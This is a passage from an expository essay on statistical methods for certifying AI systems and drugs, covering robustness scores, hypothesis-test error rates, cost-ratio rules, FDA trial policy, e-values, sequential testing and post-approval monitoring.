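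A score for one photo says little about a whole category, so Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extended the method. gRoMA draws a sample of inputs from a category, runs RoMA on each one that the system classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of that average. For n independent scores that must lie within a range of width R, the chance that their average is too high by t or more is at most

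exp(−2nt² / R²).

In their experiment, with 100 images per category, average scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. They put the chance of an error above 5 percentage points at less than 0.16% in every category.

That last figure is too optimistic. Robustness scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so R should be 1, and with 100 images the formula then gives a chance of up to 61%. The gRoMA paper got its much smaller figure by setting the range to five of the scores' standard deviations either side. Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that the scores cannot fall outside, and a sample of 100 cannot establish one. With R at 1, a margin of 5 points with 95% confidence requires 600 images per category.

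### The check against exact counts

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with Exact Count, a slow method that divides up all possible inputs and calculates exactly what share of them cause a failure. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small artificial networks, and RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact figure on all six.

An error of one percentage point can change an approval decision. On one network the exact failure rate was 10.6% and RoMA estimated 9.6%, so a regulator relying on RoMA to enforce a 10% limit would have approved a network that fails too often. RoMA's estimate of the failure rate was too low for four of the six networks. All six failed at least 10% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate RoMA is for rates of 1% or lower. The researchers also ran RoMA on five networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance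 system, and it estimated robustness between 97.2% and 99.2% in under 16 minutes each. Exact Count ran out of time on all five, so there are no exact results to check those estimates against.

### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with a camera system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. They borrow the aviation target of one failure in a billion operating hours and divide it among three kinds of disturbance: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. Each gets a weight for how often the car meets it:

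total risk ≈ Σ (weight × chance of failure under that disturbance).

The failure rates for all conditions, each multiplied by the share of driving in which the condition occurs, must not add up to more than the authority's limit. Suppose, for simplicity, that the limit is 0.1%, noise is always present, glare affects 10% of driving and scratches affect 1%. The authority could then allow a failure rate of 0.05% under noise, 0.3% under glare and 2% with a scratched lens, because these contribute 0.05%, 0.03% and 0.02% to the total. Such a list gives engineers a target for each condition and lets critics dispute any figure in it.

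The example contains no test data, sample size or result. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and leave the certification of a real system to future work, so it shows how an authority could write the requirement but not that anyone could meet it. They say a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for this target at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. If we treat the target as a rate per image, the inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion images, even if the system fails on none of them. The exact binomial bound would require about 4.6 billion images without a failure, which is 500 million times fewer but still out of reach for most developers.

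### Robustness and the failure rate in use

A more basic difficulty with the scheme is that gRoMA only examines inputs the system already gets right, and measures how often small disturbances would change the answer. The network in the gRoMA experiment had a test accuracy of 93.7%, so it misclassified 6.3% of ordinary, undisturbed images. Its robustness scores, all above 99.5%, leave those errors out. A buyer who read them as overall accuracy would expect fewer than 1 error in 200 images but get more than 12.

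An emergency-call system that marked every call as urgent would be perfectly robust, because changes in wording or line noise would never alter its answer. In the braking example, the developer samples only images of pedestrians that the system classified correctly, so the calculation leaves out any pedestrian the system misses on a clear day with a clean lens. Levy and Perl describe their certificate as a bound on the system's true failure rate, but with these tools it bounds only one contribution to that rate.

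Testing on perturbed copies is still useful. The copies need no new labels, since a truck with a little noise is still a truck, and they can reveal a fragile system that did well on clean images. But a thousand copies of one truck are not independent cases, so they can't replace the random sample that Nessler and colleagues ask for. A regulator could require both tests, or apply realistic disturbances to randomly drawn cases and count every wrong answer, whether or not the system was right before the disturbance.

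### When the scores are not normal

Levy and colleagues also tested two versions of a small language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they imitated typing errors by changing single letters, the scores failed the normality check even after transformation. RoMA's method still gave estimates of 94.44% and 93.94%. There were few enough possible letter changes to test them all, which gave the true values of 94.61% and 93.84%.

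The estimates were good, but the formal guarantee no longer held, and Levy and Perl accept that such a result can't support a certificate. One solution they offer is to test every possible input, which is rarely feasible. The other is to narrow or redefine the disturbances until the scores are normally distributed, for instance by testing word substitutions instead of typing errors. This second option would undermine their own first stage, in which the authority sets the disturbances according to what users will really do, because users will still make typing errors however the scores are distributed.

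Ordinary counting would solve the problem here. A tester could draw 500 sentences at random, put one random typing error in each and count the wrong answers. If 28 were wrong, a rate of 5.6%, the exact upper bound at an alpha of 5% would be 7.6%, and the calculation wouldn't assume a bell curve. Counting becomes impractical only when failures are very rare. In those cases RoMA depends most on the far end of the curve, where a few hundred or thousand copies provide almost no data.

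Passing the normality check is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the null hypothesis is that the scores are normal. A developer who makes fewer copies is therefore more likely to pass, just as polluters were once more likely to pass water tests that were imprecise. Levy and Katz use a stricter cut-off than usual, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### Functional correctness in two companies

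Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose a simpler method that measures correct answers directly, and they tried it on two commercial systems. The company first sets a minimum, such as 70% correct. Testers then draw a sample that reflects the different types of case in real use. From the results they draw 1,000 new samples of the same size, with replacement, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Finally they calculate a capability index:

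index = (average − minimum) / (average − lower end of the range).

An index above 1 means the lower end of the range is above the minimum. The method is therefore equivalent to a hypothesis test with an alpha of about 2.5%, since only the lower end matters.

One of the systems estimates free deck space on offshore oil platforms from photos. It was right on 35 of 42 images, or 83%, against a minimum of 70%. The range was 71.4% to 92.9% and the index was 1.12, so Albertini and colleagues concluded that the company could consider deployment, with continued monitoring. But by the binomial formula, a system with a true accuracy of 70% would get at least 35 of 42 right 3.8% of the time, so this one passes at an alpha of 5% and fails at 2.5%. Resampling gives ranges that are too narrow when samples are small. If the sample contains no errors, the range has no width, as with the textbook interval,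 and calculating the index would require dividing by zero.

The other system, which detects credit card fraud, had to catch at least 98% of frauds. It caught 8,951 of 9,033, or 99.1%, with a range from 98.55% to 99.67% and an index of 1.98. The range is nearly three times as wide as 9,033 frauds should give, so the resampling may have used fewer, but the system exceeds the minimum either way. Four AI specialists, two of whom worked on the systems, told the researchers that they found the method useful and would adopt it.

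Albertini and colleagues call an index above 2 excellent, but the index depends on sample size as well as the system's quality. If the deck system had been right on 350 of 420 images, its accuracy would still be 83%, but its index would be about 3.5. Regulators would do better to publish the bound itself.

### Comparable decisions, and what they cost

If every provider had to test against the same threshold and alpha, authorities could compare products and reach the same decision on the same evidence. TÜV AUSTRIA warned in *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems* (2023) that without clear rules on test data, different certifiers could assess the same system differently. A numerical result is also easier to contest, because a competitor or consumer group that doubts a certificate can draw its own sample from the published domain and rerun the test. They can only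 do this if the criteria are public. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that TÜV AUSTRIA's full audit catalogue was not public, so other auditors could not use it directly.

Two properly run tests of the same system can disagree, so Levy and Perl go too far when they write that a new test "either confirms or defeats the original certificate". In the test with 181 cases and a 5% threshold, a system with a true failure rate of 2% passes 70% of the time, so two laboratories testing it separately would disagree 42% of the time. For a system with a 1% failure rate, the figure is about 7%. Regulators who want repeatable decisions need samples large enough for good systems to pass reliably, and a rule for combining results when tests conflict.

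The main difficulty is finding and labelling that many independent cases. Nessler and colleagues admit that many applications will inevitably require a big effort. In the fraud data, only about one transaction in 12,000 was fraudulent, so a simple random sample would need about 700,000 transactions to contain 59 frauds. Testers can reduce the sample size by drawing more cases from the critical groups and adjusting the calculation, which Nessler and colleagues allow given a precise mathematical justification.

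Updates multiply the testing required. If the emergency-call provider tests 181 calls in each of six languages, it needs 1,086 calls per version, or about 13,000 a year if it releases a new version every month. An expert has to determine the correct class for each call. Nessler and colleagues concede that frequent updates can't all be tested as rigorously, and would permit a small number of controlled changes between assessments. TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells audits, says that even its audits of complex systems have stayed within an economically justifiable scope, but it gives no prices or sample sizes.

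## The case for setting the error rate by the costs of each mistake

A regulator that applies the same alpha to every product treats all mistakes as equally serious. False approval of an emergency-call system can delay an ambulance for someone having a heart attack, while false approval of an exam-marking system leads to wrong grades that a teacher can still correct. False refusal of an emergency-call system does little harm where dispatchers already answer quickly, but much more where callers wait on hold.

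Statisticians and economists who study drug approval have worked out how to calculate the error rate from such differences. Some start from the harm each mistake does to patients, and others start from the profit the applicant makes if the drug is approved.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose the test is over and, given all the evidence, the system has probability p of being unacceptable. Let C_A be the cost of a false approval and C_R the cost of a false refusal, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Approval then has an expected cost of p · C_A and refusal an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_R. The regulator should approve if approval has the lower expected cost:

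p · C_A < (1 − p) · C_R, or p < C_R / (C_A + C_R).

If a false approval is 19 times as bad as a false refusal, the regulator can accept at most a 1/20, or 5%, chance that the system is bad. At a ratio of 99 to 1, the limit is 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%, so the regulator approves any system more likely to be good than bad. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to price either mistake in euros.

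The rule crudely assigns the same cost to every unacceptable system. With a threshold of 5%, a system that fails 5.1% of the time does only slightly more harm than one that fails 4.9%, and far less than one that fails 20%. A regulator could let the cost rise with the failure rate, but would then have to defend more numbers.

### Why alpha is not that probability

Unlike alpha, p also depends on how many applicants are unacceptable, so a 5% limit on p does not imply an alpha of 5%.

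If we assume for simplicity that every acceptable system fails 1% of the time and every unacceptable one exactly 5%, the test with 181 calls and at most 4 failures has an alpha of about 5% and a power of 96%. If 200 of 1,000 applicants are unacceptable, about 10 of them pass, along with 768 of the 800 acceptable ones, so about 1% of approvals are false. If 800 are unacceptable, 40 of them pass, along with 192 acceptable ones, so about 17% of approvals are false. With this test, an alpha of 5% means that 5% of approvals are false only if about half the applicants are unacceptable.

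These percentages are averages over all the systems that pass, and a system that only just passes is much more likely to be unacceptable than the average. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a system with a particular result is unacceptable. They equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more likely an unacceptable system is to produce that result than an acceptable one.

| Failures in 181 calls | Chance the system is unacceptable, if a fifth of applicants are | Chance the system is unacceptable, if four fifths are |
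|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 24% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 63% |

With costs of 19 to 1, the regulator should therefore allow three failures if a fifth of applicants are unacceptable, but only one if four fifths are. These limits correspond to alphas of 1.8% and 0.1%. The stricter limit also rejects more good systems. One that fails 1% of the time now passes 46% of the time instead of 96%.

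### Optimal error rates for drug trials

Drug regulators conventionally use an alpha of 2.5% for a single trial, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what alpha should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which combines the costs of each outcome with prior probabilities (those assigned before the trial) to find the design with the lowest expected cost.

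An earlier working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the model. Half the patients in a trial get the new drug, and the other half get a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either improves the measured outcome by one-eighth of a standard deviation or does nothing and has side effects, and before the trial each is equally likely. Costs are losses of health. A false approval costs 0.07 per patient for every drug, an estimate based on the harm that medical treatment does in general. A false refusal costs as much as the disease is severe:

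severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

The model also includes harm during the trial to participants who take a useless drug and to patients who wait longer for a good one because the trial is large. Montazerhodjat and Lo chose the sample size and the pass mark together to minimise the total harm.

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Optimal alpha |
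|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.15 | 1,905 | 4.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives optimal error rates of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. In this model, the conventional 2.5% is therefore much too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lenient for milder ones.

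For pancreatic cancer, refusing a drug that works does about ten times as much harm as approving one that doesn't, because dying patients have little to lose by trying a useless drug. The cost-ratio rule therefore lets the regulator approve a drug with up to a 91% chance of being useless. If half of all candidate drugs work, about 22% of the drugs approved under this rule would be useless.

Alpha is low for prostate cancer because the disease affects millions of people, which justifies a large trial, and a large trial makes both mistakes rare. The relative harm of the two mistakes doesn't explain the low alpha, since they are almost equally harmful and the cost-ratio rule would allow a 41% chance that the drug is useless. An AI regulator who knew only that false approvals were harmful therefore couldn't choose the right alpha. The regulator would also need to know how many people the system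 would affect and how much further testing would cost.

### Applicants who gamble

Isakov and colleagues treat the pool of applicants as fixed, but a lenient test attracts worse applicants. In 2016 the economist Aleksey Tetenov proposed basing the test threshold on the cost of a trial and the value of approval. Bates, Jordan and colleagues developed the idea further in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022). *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) traces the idea from Tetenov through later work.

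Imagine a company that knows its drug is useless. A trial costs C, and approval would bring in R. The drug passes by luck with probability alpha, so the company's expected profit is alpha · R − C. The gamble doesn't pay if

alpha ≤ C / R.

In Bates and colleagues' example, a trial costs $10 million and alpha, the chance that a useless drug passes, is 5%. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. With 20 useless drugs for every good one and a power of 80%, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless. The limit C/R, the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval, is 1% in this case. Lowering alpha to 0.5% would make the company lose $5 million on average again.

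AI tests can be far cheaper than drug trials, so the limit can be far lower. Suppose it costs €50 to label an emergency call and approval is worth €5 million. The 59-call test costs €2,950, and a system that fails 5% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing, which is worth about €240,000. If the rules let the developer try again with fresh calls, it would need about 21 attempts on average to pass, costing about €61,000 in total. With 130 calls and no failures allowed, the test costs €6,500 and the same system's chance of passing is worth about €6,400, so the developer loses money on average however often it tries. But a system that fails only 1% of the time would pass this test 27% of the time, so the regulator would do better with a longer test that allows some failures. It could also keep the 59-call test and charge about €240,000 per application, though small companies might not be able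 to pay that.

Bates and colleagues applied the same calculation to the FDA, assuming trial costs of $50 million. A useless drug has about a 0.06% chance of succeeding in two separate trials, so testing one doesn't pay even if approval is worth $10 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, the chance is 4.9%, and the company gains $444 million on average. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 after one positive and one negative trial. Tetenov used higher trial costs and typical profits and, according to Bates and colleagues, found that an alpha of up to 15% would still deter companies with an average drug.

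This argument conflicts with the results for deadly diseases. At an alpha of 27.9% and a trial cost of $50 million, testing a useless drug for pancreatic cancer would be profitable on average if approval were worth more than about $180 million. Bates and colleagues object that Isakov and colleagues ignore this incentive. More useless drugs would enter trials, so the assumption that half of all candidates work would be too generous, and the cost-ratio rule would itself require a lower alpha. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow makes a related point about burdens of proof in court, which also change how people behave. A regulator can combine the two approaches by calculating alpha from the harm of each mistake and then capping it at C/R.

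Bates and colleagues acknowledge that companies are rarely certain a drug is useless, and that lawsuits, insurers and fear of a bad reputation also deter them. They reply that companies have a nearly endless supply of abandoned drug candidates that would be worth trying under a lenient rule. The assumption that applicants are well informed fits AI better, since a developer can privately test its system on thousands of cases before applying.

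Their preferred scheme replaces the fixed alpha with e-values, numbers calculated from the test data that average at most 1 if the product is bad. The regulator caps the applicant's earnings at the cost of the trial multiplied by the e-value, so the maker of a bad product can't expect to earn more than it spent on the trial. For the emergency-call system, a tester could start at 1 and multiply by 0.99/0.95 for each correct call and by 0.01/0.05 for each failure. After 181 calls, the e-value would be about 1,750 with no failures but only 2.4 with four.

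The regulator doesn't need to know how much approval is worth to the applicant, who usually knows this better. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the scheme to experiments that change as results come in. The FDA doesn't cap profits, though, and an AI regulator would probably find it easier to limit the number of customers than to cap profits.

### From two drug trials to one

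For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials. At an alpha of 2.5%, a useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. Congress confirmed in 1997 that one trial with confirmatory evidence can be enough, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory explains in *A Guide to FDA's Evolving Interpretation* (2020). The confirmatory evidence can include laboratory work on how the drug acts or trials in a related disease.

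Practice moved well ahead of the convention. The trade publication BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market on one pivotal trial, meaning a trial designed to support approval. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new drug was one, and he is concerned about the strength of the evidence. One trial did not always mean an alpha of 2.5%, however. Bates and colleagues cite a review of drugs approved on a single pivotal trial from 2012 to 2016, outside cancer and rare diseases, in which every trial had a p-value below 0.5%. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the drug does nothing.)

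In February 2026 Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, who then led the FDA's biologics centre and the agency itself, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default for FDA approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), they argue that requiring two trials made sense when biologists understood less about how drugs work. A second trial, they add, gives no protection if both trials use a poor comparison treatment or a dubious outcome measure. They estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million. The FDA may still ask for two trials if it is unclear how a drug works, or if the trial measured only a short-term or substitute outcome.

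Prasad and Makary in effect argue from biology that modern candidates have a higher prior probability of working, so each needs less evidence from trials. That may be true of the drugs companies test now. But they also expect "a surge in drug development" in response, and if the incentive argument is right, part of any surge will be weak candidates. If trials cost $50 million in total, testing a useless drug under the two-trial rule is profitable only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. With one trial, the threshold falls to $2 billion at an alpha of 2.5%, or $10 billion at 0.5%, so the incentive to test weak candidates depends heavily on how convincing the single trial has to be.

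In June 2026 the FDA addressed this in a revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a company that relies on one trial will generally have to show either that the trial is "highly persuasive" or that the confirmatory evidence is "strong". The public could comment until 22 September (Goodwin, *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

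Former senior FDA officials also criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). In July the professional society RAPS reported a retreat from policies that Makary had issued in journal articles (*Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*).

Another draft guidance, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), came out in January and goes further towards the cost-ratio rule. It lets a company and the agency agree on a success criterion of the form

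Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. They can choose c so that alpha stays at 2.5%. They can also use the probability directly and ask whether, say, a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough for this disease. A third option is to choose the criterion that minimises expected loss, counting the harm of approving an ineffective drug and of refusing an effective one. In the notation of the cost-ratio rule, c would be C_A / (C_A + C_R), or 95% for costs of 19 to 1. The draft also suggests simulating what share of the trials that conclude a drug works are right, which is the base-rate calculation from the 1,000 applicants. It is non-binding and gives no cost ratio for any disease.

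### Disputed priors, political costs and predictability

Critics object that a prior is a matter of opinion and that applicants will argue for a favourable one. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's analysis, raising the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% raises the optimal alpha from 27.9% to 51.2%, which makes a useless drug more likely to pass than to fail. An AI developer could argue for a favourable prior by submitting only its best internal results.

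To guard against this, the FDA draft recommends that companies fix and justify the prior before the trial, set the rules for including earlier studies before they search for them, and look for unfavourable evidence too. They should often give older data less weight. Without such a discount, results from adults could satisfy the success criterion for a children's drug before any child had taken it. The same could happen if an AI developer carried over test results from an earlier model.

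*Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) points out that conventional trials also use prior information, for instance to choose the sample size. The draft guidance treats the prior as information from before the study, not as a personal belief.

More data also make the prior less important. In the emergency-call example, a regulator who believed a fifth of applicants were unacceptable would allow three failures in 181 calls, while one who believed four fifths were unacceptable would allow one. With 426 calls, they would allow nine and eight. AI regulators have little history from which to estimate the share of unacceptable applicants, so they would probably do better to require a larger sample than to argue at length about the prior.

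A harder objection is that deciding how much each mistake matters is political. Drug researchers can at least measure both mistakes in lost health, but there is no agreed unit for comparing the harm to a job applicant whom software wrongly rejects with the time an employer saves. Even for drugs, Montazerhodjat and Lo use the same figure for the side effects of every treatment.

A fixed alpha doesn't avoid the political choice, though. A regulator who allows four failures in 181 calls when four fifths of applicants are unacceptable will approve some systems that have a 63% chance of being unacceptable. That makes sense only if a false refusal does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a false approval, which few people would say of emergency calls. Montazerhodjat and Lo did a similar calculation for drugs and found that a conventional trial, with an alpha of 2.5% and a power of 90%, would be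 optimal for a mild disease with about 17,500 patients. They suggest that a board of patients, carers, doctors, company executives and officials estimate the harm from each mistake, and that the FDA make the final decision so that no group can exploit the process. An AI regulator could ask such a board to sort uses into a few classes, with harm ratios of perhaps 1, 19 and 99 to 1, since the data would hardly support finer distinctions.

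Applicants also want to know in advance what they must achieve. Flexible standards have caused problems in drug regulation, where Prasad and Makary say manufacturers were confused about when one trial would be enough. But the cost-ratio rule can be as predictable as a fixed alpha if the regulator publishes the cost ratio and the prior for each type of product before testing starts. It can turn them into a simple pass mark, such as at most three failures in 181 calls, or agree the numbers with each applicant beforehand, as the FDA has done for some diagnostic AI. The regulator would have to revise the prior as it learned more about applicants, but could do so on fixed dates and only for later applications.

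Even then, a careful developer in a field full of bad products faces a stricter test because of its competitors. When four fifths of applicants are unacceptable, a system with a 1% failure rate has only a 46% chance of passing a test of 181 calls. A test of 426 calls that allows eight failures raises that chance to 97%, but the developer has to pay for another 245 labelled calls.

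## The case for provisional approval and continued testing

A developer could collect many of those extra calls while a few control rooms already use the system. Supporters of provisional approval want regulators to apply this approach generally, allowing limited, supervised use on fairly weak evidence and demanding stronger evidence before wider use.

### Staged authorisation in the United Kingdom

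The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations a year later. It wants new AI models to start with something like a learner driver's L-plates (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision and tight limits. If it performed safely there, the MHRA would grant a fuller authorisation. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology group, says that generative AI can behave differently in different circumstances and can change after release, so regulators can't rely on a single approval.

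HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a first stage in which the manufacturer would work with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, apply extra risk controls, and gather the evidence for full authorisation. Manufacturers and healthcare providers would share responsibility for monitoring. Manufacturers would report falling performance and new risks, and the MHRA could fine those that break the law. Neither HTN's summary nor the MHRA's announcement gives a failure threshold, an error rate or a number of cases for moving from one stage to the next.

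The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) describe an earlier proposal to accredit providers in tiers, with earlier access for those best prepared. Members thought someone first had to define "AI readiness", and that early access should not reduce the manufacturer's duty to show its system is safe. There is a small precedent in a pilot scheme that let the MHRA (2025) give patients controlled access to a device that addressed an unmet clinical need but hadn't been through a full conformity assessment.

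MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepts all 44 recommendations. But on staged authorisation, the government has so far committed only to exploring new pathways, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

Limiting the number of users does not by itself justify weaker evidence. If one control room in fifty uses the emergency-call system, a false approval does a fiftieth of the harm, but a false refusal also loses a fiftieth of the benefit, so the ratio between them stays the same. Supervision does change the ratio. Suppose a false approval normally does 19 times as much harm as a false refusal, and a dispatcher who checks every call catches nine errors in ten. The ratio falls to 1.9 to 1, and the regulator can accept a 34% chance that the system is unacceptable instead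 of 5%. In practice the ratio would fall less, because checking every call uses up much of the time the system saves. Limited use also produces evidence, and a bad system is easier to remove from one control room than from fifty.

### Checking a 5% test repeatedly

If evidence arrives gradually, a regulator will want to check it as it comes in. Repeated checks with an ordinary statistical test raise the chance of a false approval, which is why the FDA makes blood establishments choose their sampling plan in advance.

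Suppose the regulator approves the system as soon as the exact upper bound on its failure rate falls below 5%, at an alpha of 5%. A system that fails exactly 5% of the time then has five chances to pass in the first 181 calls. The first requires 59 calls without a failure, and each later chance allows one more failure than the one before.

| Check after | Chance that the system has passed by then |
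|---|---|
| 59 calls | 4.8% |
| 93 calls | 7.5% |
| 124 calls | 9.3% |
| 153 calls | 10.6% |
| 181 calls | 11.7% |

At the second check, for example, a system that did not pass the first can pass only if it had exactly one failure in the first 59 calls (a 15.1% chance) and none in the next 34 (17.5%), which adds 2.6 percentage points to its chance of passing. Checking after every call would give the same 11.7%, because the permitted number of failures rises only at these five points. With no limit on the number of calls, the system would be certain to pass eventually, because its record would at some point look good enough by chance.

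### A test that can stop at any time

A sequential test controls its error rate no matter how often anyone looks at the data. The e-values that Bates and colleagues use to cap profits also work for sequential testing.

Imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and bets on every call that the system is better than the threshold. A correct answer multiplies the gambler's money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and a failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the true failure rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

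0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the system is worse than that, the gambler loses money on average. The e-value is the amount the gambler has at any moment.

In a fair game, a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning €1 into €20. If more than 1 in 20 gamblers reached €20 and went home, the average gambler would end up with more than €1, which fair bets don't allow. The same reasoning works for any alpha:

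P(the e-value ever reaches 1/alpha) ≤ alpha.

A regulator with an alpha of 5% can therefore approve the system once the e-value reaches 20. If the system gets its first 40 calls right, the e-value rises to 5.2. A failure on call 41 reduces it to 1.04, which wipes out nearly all the evidence so far. If the next 72 calls are correct, the e-value reaches 20.3 on call 113 and the system passes. Without the failure, it would have passed on call 73.

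| Failures | Calls needed in a fixed test | Calls needed in the sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |
| 4 | 181 | 233 |

The sequential test needs more calls for any given number of failures, but it can stop early. A system that fails 1% of the time passes it after about 122 calls on average. The 181-call fixed test passes the same system 96% of the time, while the sequential test passes it only 84% of the time within 181 calls, so a developer who can't make more than 181 calls might still prefer the fixed test. A system that fails 5% of the time has just under a 5% chance of passing the sequential test, even if testing never ends.

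The figures 0.99 and 0.01 express a guess that a good system fails 1% of the time. A wrong guess doesn't raise the risk of false approval, but it can make an acceptable system less likely to pass. With this bet, an acceptable system that fails 3% of the time has only about an even chance of ever passing. With 0.97 and 0.03, it would pass eventually, after about 600 calls on average. Testers may change the bet as they learn more, provided they set it before they see the next result.

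E-values also make it easy to combine tests. If one laboratory finds no failures in 50 calls, its e-value is 7.9. If another finds one failure in 80 different calls, its e-value is 5.2. Neither is enough alone, but their product is 41, so together they justify approval. This works only if everyone reports every test, including those with unfavorable results.

A regulator could require a higher e-value at each stage of authorisation, such as 5 from tests before release in one control room, 20 for a region and 100 for the whole country. A system with no failures would reach these levels after 40, 73 and 112 calls. A system whose failure rate is at the threshold would have at most a 20% chance of ever reaching the first level, 5% for the second and 1% for the third. But calls from a well-prepared control room are evidence about control rooms of that kind, so the tests for each extension should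 include cases from the places being added.

### Monitoring after approval

After approval, the tester can reverse the bet to look for evidence that the system has become worse. Each failure multiplies the e-value by 5, and each correct call multiplies it by 0.95/0.99. If the regulator withdraws the system when this e-value reaches 20, a system whose failure rate stays at 1% has at most a 5% chance of ever being wrongly withdrawn. But after a long good record the e-value is close to zero, so it would take too long to reach 20 if the system suddenly got worse. Testers therefore need to start new bets from time to time and divide the 5% chance of wrongful withdrawal among them.

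deVadoss simulated a related kind of monitor on 2,000 streams of 2,000 tasks each, with a failure rate that rose halfway through. When it rose from 2% to 20%, the monitor triggered an alarm in every stream, after 55 tasks on average. When it rose to 8%, only 45% of streams had an alarm, with an average delay of 490 tasks. With a 5% threshold, more than half of the systems that had become unacceptable would have stayed in use for another 1,000 tasks. Continued testing is therefore good at catching a collapse in quality but can easily miss a moderate decline.

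### Updates and repeat applications

Each new version of a system and each reapplication after a refusal needs a new decision. If a developer submits 24 versions that all fail exactly 5% of the time, and each gets a separate test at an alpha of 5%, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. deVadoss compares three ways of allocating alpha across such a series.

Under halving, the first application gets an alpha of 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, so the chance of at least one false approval in the whole series is at most 5%. Under resetting, which deVadoss describes as the usual practice, every application gets the full 5%, which limits the chance of a false approval in each test but not across the series.

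The third method, alpha-investing, treats alpha as money. A failed test at a given alpha costs the developer alpha/(1 − alpha), and an approval earns up to 0.05. A developer with a budget of 0.0475 who takes a test at an alpha of 2% has 0.027 left if the version fails and 0.0975 if it passes. The method guarantees that

expected false approvals / (expected approvals + 0.95) ≤ 5%.

Under the formula, roughly one in twenty approvals may be false for a developer with many approvals. If every version a developer submits is unacceptable, the formula allows at most 0.05 false approvals in total on average, however often the developer applies.

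deVadoss tried the methods on 5,000 simulated series of 24 applications, with 400 test cases per application. No real AI system took part. Of the simulated versions, 70% failed 2% of the time and the rest failed exactly 5% of the time.

| Method | Acceptable versions that passed | Series with at least one false approval |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 21% | 1% |
| Resetting | 94% | 23% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% |

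When the bad versions failed 8% of the time, false approvals almost disappeared under all three methods.

With halving, almost nothing passed after the fifteenth application, but the simulation kept every test at 400 cases. With a sequential test tuned to a 2% failure rate, a system of that quality would need about 300 calls on average for its first application and about 1,600 for its 24th. That is a lot of testing, but it isn't impossible for a developer who applies a few times a year.

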